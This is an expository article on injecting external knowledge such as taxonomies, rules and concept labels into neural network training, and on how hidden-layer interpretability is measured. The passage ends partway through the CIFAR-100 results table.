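# Adding external knowledge to neural network training, and whether it makes the network's internal structure more interpretable

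## The kinds of knowledge and the argument to be tested

Knowledge injection means using knowledge from outside the training examples to shape a neural network while it learns. That knowledge might be a classification of living things, a handful of logical rules, a medical ontology or a list of properties that experts have marked in each picture. People inject it to train with fewer examples or to keep a network's answers within known constraints. Many also expect that, as a side benefit, the network's internal structure will become easier for a person to understand. The practice is common, and *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 117 methods for it, nearly all of them designed for neural networks.

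### A classifier with three classes

A network that sorts photographs into maple, oak and shark receives each photograph as a list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. These numbers pass through layers of units. Each unit, or artificial neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function σ to the sum, so that inputs x and weights w give the activation σ(w·x). The last layer has one unit per class, and a final step turns its three numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers, and a network with many of them is called deep. A hidden layer's representation of a photograph is the list of activations it produces for that photograph.

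Training sets the weights. Each training photograph has a label, which becomes a target such as (1, 0, 0) for maple, and a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the target. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If a maple photograph gets 0.6 for maple, 0.3 for oak and 0.1 for shark, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The training algorithm works backwards from the output layer, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many photographs.

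If we swap the probabilities of the two wrong answers, so that oak gets 0.1 and shark 0.3, the loss is still 0.51. It penalizes mistaking a maple for a shark exactly as much as mistaking it for an oak, because the labels don't record that maples and oaks are both trees. The network may still end up treating maples and oaks alike because they look alike, but it will have learned this from the pixels.

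Hidden layers are hard to read for a separate reason. Ciatto and colleagues distinguish local representations, in which each number measures one identifiable concept, from distributed ones, in which a single number means almost nothing without the others. Neural networks usually learn distributed representations, so someone who finds that one hidden unit has an activation of 0.8 learns almost nothing about why the network answered "maple".

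### Five forms of knowledge

Von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, define knowledge as validated information about relations between entities in certain contexts. They call a method "informed" only if the knowledge exists before training and separately from the data. For the three-class network, such knowledge could take any of five forms.

A taxonomy is a tree of classes ordered by the relation "is a kind of". For example, maple and oak are kinds of tree, a tree is a kind of plant, a shark is a kind of fish, and a fish is a kind of animal. An ontology is a formal description of classes, their properties and the relations among them. A taxonomy is the simplest form of ontology. A fuller ontology of the same classes could add that trees have bark, sharks have fins, and nothing is both a plant and an animal.

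A logical rule joins statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then", as in "if maple, then tree" or "if the picture shows an acorn on a twig, then oak". A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (oak, bears, acorns) or (shark, lives in, sea). Concept annotation labels individual pictures with concepts, which are properties that a person can name. An annotator records whether each photograph shows winged seeds, an acorn or a fin. Two photographs of maples can get different annotations if one was taken in winter and shows no seeds.

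These forms overlap. Von Rueden and colleagues point out that a program can turn a set of rules into a knowledge graph and back. But the forms leave out different information. The taxonomy groups maple with oak without describing what a tree looks like, and the annotations describe what is in each picture but not how the classes relate.

### Where the knowledge enters training

Knowledge can enter through the *targets*. If the target for a maple changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.1, 0), the loss is lowest when the network gives oak a probability of 0.1. Alternatively, the network can have extra outputs for "tree", "fish", "plant" and "animal", with each photograph labelled at every level of the taxonomy.

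It can also enter through the *loss or the output layer*. Von Rueden and colleagues write the general form as

total loss = λ₁ · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ₂ · R(f) + λ₃ · Lₖ(f(xᵢ), xᵢ)

where f is the network, xᵢ a photograph and yᵢ its label. L is the ordinary loss, R a general regularisation term, and Lₖ the degree to which the network's answers violate the knowledge; the three λ values set the weight of each term. Lₖ does not contain the label, so it works on unlabelled photographs too. Suppose the network has separate outputs for "maple" and "tree" and gives them 0.8 and 0.3. A simple penalty for breaking "if maple, then tree" is the excess of the first over the second, here 0.5. Magnini, Ciatto and Omicini (2022), in *A view to a KILL*, get a similar effect without touching the loss function. They attach an extra layer behind the outputs, which multiplies each output by one plus a penalty between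 0 and 1, and they remove the layer when training ends.

*Named hidden units* are a more direct route. The designer reserves the units of a hidden layer for "winged seeds", "acorn" and "fin", trains them on the annotations, and has the network compute the class from this layer, which is called a concept bottleneck.

Finally, the knowledge can determine the network's *connections*. A unit for "tree" might receive links only from the units for "bark" and "leaf", and send links only to "maple" and "oak". *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021) traces this idea to KBANN, a 1990 system that built a network out of logical rules. KBANN turned the rules' symbols into neurons and their dependencies into weighted links, with positive weights for conditions and negative weights for negated conditions. It then added some unnamed hidden units,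 slightly perturbed all the weights and trained the network as usual.

Surveys draw these distinctions differently. Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge*, separate changes to the input, the loss function and the architecture. Von Rueden and colleagues place both the wiring and the assignment of symbols to neurons under the "hypothesis set", the set of functions the network could learn. Distinguishing wiring from symbol assignment is useful for interpretability, because a neuron can have an assigned symbol even in a network with ordinary wiring.

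Two neighbouring practices do not count as injection in this sense. One is knowledge that a system consults only at run time. Rajaby Faghihi, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *DomiKnowS*, a software library for adding constraints to deep networks, passed a trained network's answers to a solver, which picked the best-scoring combination that obeyed the constraints. On a question-answering benchmark, accuracy rose from 74.22% to 79.05%. The solver does not alter a single weight, so the gain cannot tell anyone whether the hidden layers became more readable. (The library also offers constraints during training, and those do count.)

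A separate practice is to name hidden units or extract rules after training. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) combines the two approaches in a cycle where background knowledge is added before learning and new rules are extracted afterwards. Extraction can describe a network that never received outside knowledge, and a good description of such a network is not evidence that injecting knowledge works.

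### Why people expect injection to help

The most literal version of the claim concerns knowledge graphs. In *Semantics of the Black-Box*, Gaur, Faldu and Sheth (2020) propose merging information from a graph into a network's hidden representations. One could then follow the graph through a hidden layer and print out the concepts and relations that the network is learning, a property they call "knowledge-infused interpretability". In their education example, a model predicts a student's score. The student gets a question on projectile motion wrong, and the graph leads back to quadratic equations, a prerequisite from an earlier grade. The example illustrates what such a model would make possible, but doesn't measure what its hidden layers contain.

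Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021) make the case more fully in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*. They suggest that a model given information about the path from input to prediction might learn a path that a human can follow. Aligning the model's structure or representations with prior knowledge, they say, "brings the internals of a model closer to comprehensible concepts". One example is a biological network whose neurons stand for genes and gene functions, so that units that would otherwise have no meaning have one from the start. They also concede that nobody had a good way to quantify how much more explainable a model becomes, which is a major limitation for a survey arguing that prior knowledge improves explainability.

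Other papers make the claim in a single sentence. Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues write that explicit domain knowledge "improves the models' explainability", but the results they report for entity extraction and question answering are gains in task performance. *Taxonomic Networks* (2025) argues that a taxonomic structure "will result in more interpretable concepts".

 

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) names interpretability as a major motivation for neuro-symbolic training, which combines neural networks with symbols and rules. In its example, a system wrongly answers "rubber" to a question about a picture, and a person can read the system's intermediate symbols to see that it mistook the material of a green cylinder.

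Ciatto and colleagues make two claims. The first is that a network becomes more interpretable when injection makes it behave like something more interpretable. The second is that injection aims at "bypassing the need for transparency", because people who trust the rules and know that the network follows them have less reason to look inside. The second claim may well be right, but it concerns control over the outputs, and it could hold even if the hidden layers stayed as opaque as before.

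Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) give the most careful recent version of the argument in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. They hold that neurosymbolic models are typically "interpretable by design" when the symbolic reasoning is of bounded complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. They also distinguish systems that keep an explicit reasoning step from systems that turn the rules into a training penalty. A person can inspect an explicit step to see how the predicted symbols led to the answer, but a penalty leaves no such step to inspect after training.

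### The argument in four premises

Put together, these expectations amount to an argument with four premises:

1. The training signal expresses the knowledge.
2. Training changes the hidden layers accordingly, and not only the outputs.
3. Hidden parts of the network acquire the intended meanings.
4. The network's decisions depend on those meanings, so that reading them explains the decisions.

If all four premises hold, the network has transparency, which is the degree to which a person can tell what a decision depended on by reading the network's named hidden parts. Which premises are most in doubt depends on the entry point. Named units and ontology-based connections change the hidden layers by construction, so the uncertain premises are those about meaning and dependence. With targets and penalties, the change in the hidden layers must also be demonstrated. The signal may also carry less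 knowledge than its designer thinks. For example, the target (0.9, 0.1, 0) encodes that maples resemble oaks, but not that both are trees.

Even if the training signal expresses the knowledge, the outputs can be consistent with it while the hidden layers stay unorganised. For example, a network's last hidden layer could have three units, with every maple producing (1, 0, 0), every oak (0, 1, 0) and every shark (0, 0, 1). If the "tree" output adds the first two activations, "if maple, then tree" holds for every photograph. But maple is as far from oak as it is from shark, at a distance of √2. The network lacks semantic organisation, an arrangement in which inputs related in meaning lie close together. Magnini and colleagues' method allows this outcome because it penalises only the outputs. They tested it on poker hands, with 25,010 for training and a million for testing, to find out whether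 the rules improved predictive performance, which is a separate question from whether they organised the hidden layers.

A hidden layer may place maples near oaks and far from sharks because the tree photographs have green backgrounds and the shark photographs have blue ones. It would then place a shark photographed on a lawn among the trees. Adding rules about named units does not remove this problem. For example, the rule may be "tree if and only if leaf or bark". If the "leaf" unit responds to bark and the "bark" unit responds to leaves, the network still satisfies the rule and predicts the right class, even though both units are misnamed. Researchers call such solutions reasoning shortcuts.

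Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because both require the same action, the system can learn to represent pedestrians as red lights. This becomes dangerous if the concepts are reused in an emergency vehicle that is allowed to cross red lights. In a simpler example, a network is given three images of digits and trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule perfectly by classifying every image as a zero.

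A unit can have the correct meaning and still not explain the network's answer. An "acorn" unit could be right about every photograph while the output layer gives it a weight of zero and recognises oaks by their bark texture, which other, unnamed units detect. A person who reads "acorn: yes, class: oak" would then get a plausible but false explanation. Switching the unit off would expose the error, because the answer would not change. A subtler failure is leakage, in which a unit carries more information than its name indicates. The "leaf" unit might output 0.9 for maples and 0.7 for oaks, correctly reporting a leaf in both cases, while the output layer uses the difference to tell the species apart.

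Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues (2019) favour combining networks with symbols to make them explainable, but in *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* they object to one such design. They write that an explanation from an external knowledge base shows "what the black box should have learned, and not what it actually learned". In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) find a similar asymmetry in systems such as AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. A user can easily supply new rules of the game, but the program cannot explain why a particular move is promising. AlphaGo's rules constrain the search around the network more than the network's hidden units, so this case does not refute the claim that injecting knowledge makes a network more interpretable. It does show that a system can accept new knowledge easily and still be unable to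 explain its choices.

The claim is also comparative, since injection is supposed to make a network *more* interpretable. Maples and oaks share bark, leaves and green surroundings, so a network may place them close together even if it was never given the word "tree". Their closeness after injection is therefore evidence for the second premise only if they are closer than in the same network trained without the taxonomy.

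## How hidden structure is measured and what ordinary training already produces

A researcher can test whether maples lie closer to oaks after injection by calculating the distances between them. The later premises need other measurements, because distances cannot show whether a unit named "leaf" responds to leaves, or whether switching that unit off would change the network's answer. A network can score well on one of these measurements and badly on the others.

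### Distances between representations

A representation is a list of numbers, so it defines a point in a space with one axis per unit, and two photographs are as far apart as their points. The silhouette score condenses these distances into a measure of grouping. For one photograph, a is the mean distance to the other members of its own group, and b is the mean distance to the members of the nearest other group. The photograph's score is

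s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If an oak photograph's mean distance is 2 to the other tree photographs and 5 to those in the nearest other group, it scores (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. The maximum score is 1. A score of 0 means that the photograph is on the border between two groups, and a negative score means that it is closer to another group than to its own. The layer's score is the average over all photographs.

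The researcher chooses the groups, so it is easy to read too much into the score. Take again the hidden layer in which every maple produces (1, 0, 0), every oak (0, 1, 0) and every shark (0, 0, 1), and suppose there are many photographs of each. For a given maple, half of the other trees are maples at distance 0 and half are oaks at distance 1.41, so a is about 0.71. The sharks are also at distance 1.41, so the maple scores 0.5. It would also score 0.5 if maples were grouped with sharks instead of oaks, so the score is not evidence that the network has learned a "tree" group. The score comes entirely from how tightly each class clusters, and it would rise for any grouping of classes if a network became better at telling the classes apart.

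### Information that a probe can extract

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a layer's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. It learns a threshold and a vector w with one weight per unit. For example, a probe for trees classifies a photograph with activations h as "tree" if w·h exceeds the threshold. If the probe classifies new photographs correctly, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

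This finding is weaker than it sounds, because a probe can succeed on a layer that has no semantic organisation. In the three-unit layer, for example, a probe with weights (1, 1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5 separates trees from sharks perfectly, and weights of (1, 0, 1) work just as well for the useless category "maple or shark". When a layer separates the individual classes this cleanly, a probe will find almost any category built from them. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information, since later layers may ignore the combination of units that the probe picked out.

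### What a single unit responds to

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) named units automatically in *Network Dissection* by comparing each unit's activations with regions that people had marked in images. They studied convolutional networks, in which a hidden unit applies the same weights at every position of the image and so produces a map of activations instead of a single number. Their image collection, Broden, has labels for more than a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most marked pixel by pixel.

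For each unit, the method finds the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the collection. It enlarges the activation maps to the size of the images, keeps the regions above the threshold and compares them with the regions marked for each concept. The overlap score, intersection over union, is the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one. If a unit's regions cover 100,000 pixels across the collection, the regions marked as leaves cover 150,000 and the two share 50,000, the score is 50,000/200,000 = 0.25. A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and a layer's result is the number of different concepts its units detect.

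The 0.04 threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so the counts are more reliable for comparing networks than as absolute figures. They also asked people to judge the labels, but only for units that people had already interpreted. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the judges accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones.

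Concept induction uses an ontology for the same job. It collects the images that activate a unit strongly and those that activate it weakly, and then searches the ontology for a description that fits the first set and excludes the second. In the version that Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied to photographs of scenes, the positive set contains images with at least 80% of the unit's maximum activation and the negative set those with at most 20%. The search scores each description by its coverage, which is the share of images that it sorts correctly:

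coverage = (positives that fit + negatives that do not fit) / all images in the two sets

If "snowy mountain" fits 36 of 40 positive images and 3 of 60 negative ones, its coverage is (36 + 57)/100 = 0.93. The ontology is used only to describe a network that has already been trained, so this isn't knowledge injection.

Labels of this kind can be systematically wrong. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cartons but is labelled "cat" because many of the cartons in the image collection have cats in them. To correct this, the paper pairs each strongly activating image with the most similar image that activates the unit less than average. If the second image shows a cat without a carton, "cat" cannot explain the difference in activation. Concept induction also uses a negative set, but it takes any weakly activating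 images rather than close matches, so it can still mislabel a unit when two things usually occur together.

### Changing an activation

None of these methods shows that the network's answer depends on a unit. To test that, a researcher has to set the unit's activation to zero, or to the value it has for another photograph, and rerun the rest of the network. If switching off the "acorn" unit changes the answers for oaks but not for sharks, the network was using the unit roughly where its name suggests.

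A null result is harder to interpret. Doimo's thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025, with results from 2022) found that the last hidden layer of a sufficiently wide network can split into groups of units that carry the same information apart from independent noise. This happened only in networks that had reached zero training error and were trained with regularisation. Someone could switch off one "acorn" unit in such a network, see no change and wrongly conclude that acorns don't matter, because the other units in the group still carry the same information. Intervening on groups of units reduces this problem.

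### Why orderly distances do not make units readable

Suppose a layer has two units, "leaf" and "fin", and a photograph of a maple gives (1, 0) while one of a shark gives (0, 1). Rotating all representations by 45 degrees changes the maple to (0.71, −0.71) and the shark to (0.71, 0.71). The first unit now has the same activation for both photographs, and the second is negative for leaves and positive for fins, so neither name fits its unit any more. But the two points are still 1.41 apart, and the next layer can recover the old values by first reversing the rotation.

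The same argument holds for any number of units. If the original network computes g(r) from a representation r, and Q is a rotation, a second network can pass on Qr and compute g(QᵀQr). Since QᵀQ leaves r unchanged, both networks give the same answer for every photograph. The rotation changes the readings of individual units but preserves every distance, so the silhouette score stays the same. A linear probe also performs exactly as well once its weights are rotated the same way.

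Bau and colleagues applied this rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. A random rotation reduced the number of different concepts that had a detector by 80%, and the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant loss in both networks it tested. Even a high silhouette score therefore cannot establish that a layer's units are readable.

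The argument allows for ordinary training to favor some rotations over others, and the random rotation's effect on the number of detectors suggests that it does. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) traces the special role of single units to the activation function. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces each unit's value with zero if it is negative. If the rotation comes before this step, ReLU turns the maple's (0.71, −0.71) into (0.71, 0), and rotating back gives (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). Godfrey and colleagues proved that the only invertible linear changes that can be made before ReLU and undone after it, without affecting the result, are reordering the units and multiplying each one by a positive number, neither of which alters what a unit responds to.

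They then tested the explanation on three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Rotation lowered the number of interpretable units in a standard ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers. It did not lower the number in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU activation function at the end of each block of layers, and it raised the number in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks an activation function there. Before rotation, both of these networks had far fewer interpretable units than the standard ResNet-50. So the choice of activation function can affect how interpretable the units are, even when training uses no outside knowledge.

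A layer can also contain readable information when its individual units are not readable. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for readable combinations of units in an early layer of a ResNet-50. A clustering algorithm gave them 256 directions, each a weighted combination of the layer's 256 units. They scored each unit and each direction by how similar its five most strongly activating images were to one another. By this score, the directions were more interpretable than the units. The score is only a stand-in for human judgement, and it matched people's choices reasonably well only in early layers, so the comparison was limited to an early layer. The result gives little support to claims about named hidden units, because a person reading the units one by one would miss what the layer contains.

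### What networks contain without injected knowledge

Doimo found a class hierarchy in the hidden layers of the 152-layer network ResNet152, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, even though its training targets treat all 1,000 classes as equally different. He estimated the density of the representations around each image, located the density peaks and checked which classes they contained. At layer 34 there was a single peak. By layer 97 there were two, one for animals and one for objects, and the peaks for the final classes emerged at around layer 140. Clustering the peaks at the output recovered a tree of related classes, so the general division was still present after the finer ones had formed. Animals and objects also separated early in training, and the finer classes later.

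A Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, also developed a similar hierarchy, but more gradually, starting in its middle layers. Image GPT, a generative model that learns without labels, had no peaks that matched ImageNet's classes. But in its middle layers, an image's nearest neighbours tended to belong to the same class as the image, so some semantic organisation arises from the images alone.

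In *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) extracted hierarchies from CLIP models, which learn to give an image and its caption similar representations. They took the representations of class names such as "cat", "dog" and "car", clustered them step by step, and named each cluster after the closest word in a list of concepts. The tree from a large model was more plausible than the tree from a smaller one, with classification accuracies of 92% and 46%. The large model also had a better text prompt, so its size may not explain the whole difference. CLIP is a weaker example of structure without injected knowledge, because its captions are full of human statements about what things are. Keser and colleagues also warn that a network could group frogs, cats, dogs and horses by the usual background of their photographs instead of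 by biology.

Massidda and Bacciu provide evidence about individual units in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They studied three ordinary scene classifiers using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by relations such as "is a kind of". If people had marked dogs and cats in an image, the method could derive the region for "animal" without further marking, which raised the number of usable object concepts from 672 to 1,177. The method then linked units to units in later layers when their concepts were close in WordNet. The resulting clusters have related meanings because the method builds them that way, so the informative results come from Massidda and Bacciu's interventions.

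In AlexNet, one cluster had 27 units that matched six clothing concepts, including shirts, sweaters and trousers. Switching it off lowered top-five accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses, by 8 percentage points for clothing stores, 6 for gift shops and 5 for dressing rooms. Few of the 365 scene classes were noticeably affected. When only the units that matched "jersey", the cluster's most frequent concept, were switched off, accuracy for clothing stores fell by 5 points. The other losses were more scattered, with hardware stores and castles among the five worst-affected classes. Some of the difference may come from switching off fewer units, and a random set of 27 units would have been a stricter control. Even so, the network's answers depended on units whose concepts fit the affected classes, although nobody had trained those units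 to match concepts.

Massidda and Bacciu also fitted probe-like directions for six animal concepts in two successive layers of a ResNet-18 and measured how the directions influenced one another. Strengthening "vertebrate" in the earlier layer raised "animal" in the later one at about 86% of the image positions that showed an animal (50% would mean no consistent influence). When they assigned the concepts at random, the average influence disappeared.

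The concept-induction studies of 2026 test how many units in ordinary networks can be named accurately. Sen Sarma and colleagues trained a classifier on ten scene categories from the SUN2012 collection, reaching 92.7% validation accuracy, and named the 64 units of its last hidden layer using a hierarchy of concepts from Wikipedia. They then searched the web for up to 100 new images per label. A label passed if at least 80% of its test images activated the unit, and 32 of the 64 labels passed. In a statistical test on further images, 29 of these 32 units also responded significantly more strongly to their own label than to other labels. The other three were labeled "cars", "plant" and "field".

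These results are weaker than the count of 29 suggests. The "fence" unit responded to 99% of the fence images but also to 78% of the images for other labels, so its activity is weak evidence of a fence. The "crosswalk" unit was far more selective, responding to 81% of the crosswalk images and 23% of the others. Six of the 32 units had the label "snowy mountain", one of the ten categories the network had learned to recognise. Since this layer feeds directly into the output, some of its units may have names mainly because they track the output classes, which are already named.

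In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Das and Hitzler (2026) tried the same approach on sound. They trained one network to classify five music genres and another to classify five instruments, with accuracies of 94% and 81%. Each network received 57 acoustic measurements of a three-second clip. They turned some of these measurements into tags, for example by calling the lowest quarter of values "soft" and the highest quarter "loud". They then searched for combinations of tags that described each of the 32 units in the last hidden layer. After they checked the descriptions on separate clips and ran a statistical test, 7 units in the genre network and 9 in the instrument network had a supported description, such as "pure and soft" or "loud and noisy".

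This test was easier to pass than the one for scenes. A unit only had to activate for half of the clips that matched its description, which meant five of ten. The tags also come from the same measurements that the networks received as input, so it is less surprising that some units track them. Das and Hitzler compare their results with earlier ones, including 23 of 64 units for a text classifier, but the thresholds differed, so the percentages are a poor way to rank image, text and sound.

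*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) is a larger study of crop images. It described units by visual properties such as edges and textures instead of objects, and covered five datasets, four network designs, three depths and five positions within the image. Of 48,013 pairs of a unit and a property, 13,164 (27.4%) held up on new images. The rate averaged 40.2% in middle layers and 12.0% in deep ones. The deep layers may well respond to things texture measurements cannot express, so the drop does not show that they are less meaningful.

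Earlier work had shown that classifiers trained on some of these datasets could recognise crops from patches that were mostly background. The more important finding for interpretability is that units in networks trained on those datasets were neither especially readable nor especially unreadable. Cassava, a dataset with a strong background effect, had the lowest validation rate at 19.2%, and sugarcane, with a moderate one, had the highest at 40.5%. Units can therefore have well-supported descriptions even when the network relies on the wrong part of the picture.

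### What a fair test of injection needs

All of this structure is the baseline that an injected network has to beat. The uninjected network used for comparison should have the same architecture and training data, because ordinary design choices change these measures substantially. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a routine rescaling of activations during training, sharply reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet while accuracy barely changed, at 50.5% against 50.0%. They also removed AlexNet's later layers and tripled the width of its last convolutional layer, which produced many more detectors but lowered accuracy by half a point. If an injection method also adds units, readers could easily mistake an effect of the extra width for an effect of the knowledge.

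The two networks should also have similar accuracy. As the example with maples and sharks showed, tighter classes raise the silhouette score for any grouping, so a network that has only become a better classifier can look better organised. If injection raises accuracy, the researcher can compare the networks at a point in training where their accuracies match. Even then, readability needs to be measured directly. Bau and colleagues tested several networks by training a linear classifier on their fixed activations to recognise human actions. Networks with more object detectors generally did better, but the best one was a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, which had fewer detectors than a ResNet-152 trained on scenes.

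A single training run per method is not enough. Three repeats of AlexNet from different random starting weights reached similar numbers of detectors, which suggests that a few runs can give a usable estimate of the spread in such totals. Individual units are less stable across runs. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another through a fitted connecting layer. The combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals when this layer could mix the units freely. Accuracy fell noticeably when the layer could only reorder and rescale them, though by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers. The two networks held similar information but divided it among their units differently, so a convincing "leaf" unit in one run may have no counterpart in the next.

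Finally, the measure must not come from the injected knowledge. If training pulls together classes that are close in WordNet, a high silhouette score for WordNet groups on new photographs confirms that the training worked, which supports the second premise, but it does not show that a person would find the layer easier to understand. Better evidence would come from concepts not used in training, such as the parts and materials labeled in Broden, or from testing whether people can predict which photographs will activate a unit.

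## Putting class hierarchies and similarities into the training targets

The easiest place to add a taxonomy is the training target, because the architecture and loss function can stay the same. A target that assigns some probability to "oak" for a photograph of a maple expresses part of the taxonomy, so the main doubt is whether the hidden layers change accordingly.

### From a taxonomy to a target

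*Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (Perotti, Bertolotto and colleagues, 2023) gives a general recipe for "semantically augmented labels". A one-hot target, such as (1, 0, 0), has a single 1. The recipe mixes this target with a list of similarities between the classes, calculated from one descriptive vector per class.

For a taxonomy, the vector records the class's path up the tree. Take a small tree with the classes maple, oak and shark, and above them the groups "tree" and "fish". Three positions of the vector stand for the class and two for the group:

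- maple: (1, 0, 0, 1, 0)
- oak: (0, 1, 0, 1, 0)
- shark: (0, 0, 1, 0, 1)

Multiplying two vectors position by position and adding the products counts the levels at which the two classes share a node. Maple scores 2 with itself, 1 with oak and 0 with shark. If E is the matrix with these vectors as its rows, EEᵀ contains the scores for all pairs, and its row for maple is (2, 1, 0). Dividing the row by its sum gives (0.67, 0.33, 0). The final target is

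target = β · one-hot target + (1 − β) · similarities

With β = 0.4, the target for maple is 0.4 · (1, 0, 0) + 0.6 · (0.67, 0.33, 0) = (0.8, 0.2, 0).

Perotti and colleagues don't mention dividing by the row sum. Without this step, the target would be (1.6, 0.6, 0), which no set of probabilities can match. Cross-entropy would be lowest when the prediction is proportional to the target, at about (0.73, 0.27, 0). The method would still work, but you could no longer read the true class's intended probability directly from β.

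The method works with any vectors, so the knowledge doesn't have to come from a taxonomy. Perotti and colleagues also used GloVe, a collection of word vectors learned from how often words occur together in text. GloVe places "sea" near "dolphin", "crab" and "shark", while a taxonomy puts a body of water far from animals.

### How the target acts on the last hidden layer

For a target t and a prediction p, cross-entropy is −Σ tₖ ln pₖ, summed over the classes k. Suppose one network gives a maple photograph the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for maple, oak and shark, and another gives it (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). A one-hot target produces a loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.357 for both. With the target (0.8, 0.2, 0), the losses are

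−0.8 ln 0.7 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.607

−0.8 ln 0.7 − 0.2 ln 0.1 = 0.746

so leaning towards shark now costs more than leaning towards oak. The new target also penalises certainty. A network that answers (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) is right about the maple, but its loss is 1.07. The minimum is 0.500, when the prediction equals the target.

To see how this affects the hidden layers, write h for the photograph's representation in the last hidden layer and wₖ for the output weights of class k, so that the class's score is wₖ·h. The loss falls fastest if h moves in the direction

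Σ (tₖ − pₖ) wₖ

For the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a one-hot target, the differences t − p are (0.3, −0.2, −0.1), so training pushes the maple's representation away from the oak weights twice as hard as from the shark weights. The more a maple's representation resembles an oak's, the harder ordinary training pushes them apart. With the augmented target, the differences are (0.1, 0, −0.1), and the push away from oak disappears. If the network assigns only 0.1 to oak and 0.2 to shark, the differences are (0.1, 0.1, −0.2), and training pulls the maple's representation towards the oak weights. Photographs of oaks have the target (0.2, 0.8, 0), so the same mechanism pulls their representations towards the maple weights. Training then adjusts the earlier layers to help produce the new h.

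These targets push the network to represent maples and oaks similarly, but they don't force it to. If the last hidden layer is the three-unit layer in which maples are as far from oaks as from sharks, the output layer can still give maples the scores ln 0.8, ln 0.2 and −10. These scores yield almost exactly the probabilities (0.8, 0.2, 0), and the same method works for the other classes. The loss is then almost at its minimum, but all the knowledge about similarity is in the output weights, and the hidden layer is as unorganised as before.

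### The CIFAR-100 experiment

Perotti and colleagues tested their targets on CIFAR-100, which contains 60,000 photographs of 32×32 pixels. Its 100 classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five, such as "trees", which contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. Their taxonomy adds three broader levels of 8, 4 and 2 groups and a root. They trained a Wide ResNet, a standard convolutional network, separately with one-hot targets, taxonomy targets (β = 0.4) and word-vector targets (β = 0.7), and repeated the training from different random starts. For comparison, they retrained hierarchy-aware features, a 2022 method by Garg, Sani and Anand that trains a separate classifier for each level of the taxonomy on a shared hidden layer.

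One of their measures, mistake severity, comes from Bertinetto and colleagues in 2020. For each misclassified photograph, it counts how many levels one must climb from the true class to reach a group that also contains the predicted class, and it averages these counts. Mistaking a maple for an oak counts as 1. If the only group containing both classes is the root, the mistake counts as 5.

| | One-hot | Taxonomy | Word vectors | Hierarchy-aware features |
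|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 error | 22.46% | 22.72% | 22.21% | 22.42% |
| Top-5 error | 6.23% | 7.40% | 6.31% | 6.41% |
| Mistake severity | 2.364 | 2.218 | 2.307 | 2.251 |
| Silhouette, 100 classes | 0.211 | 0.280 | 0.299 | 0.232 |
| Silhouette, 20 superclasses | 0.083 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.163 |
| Silhouette, 2 coarsest groups | 0.037 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.136 |

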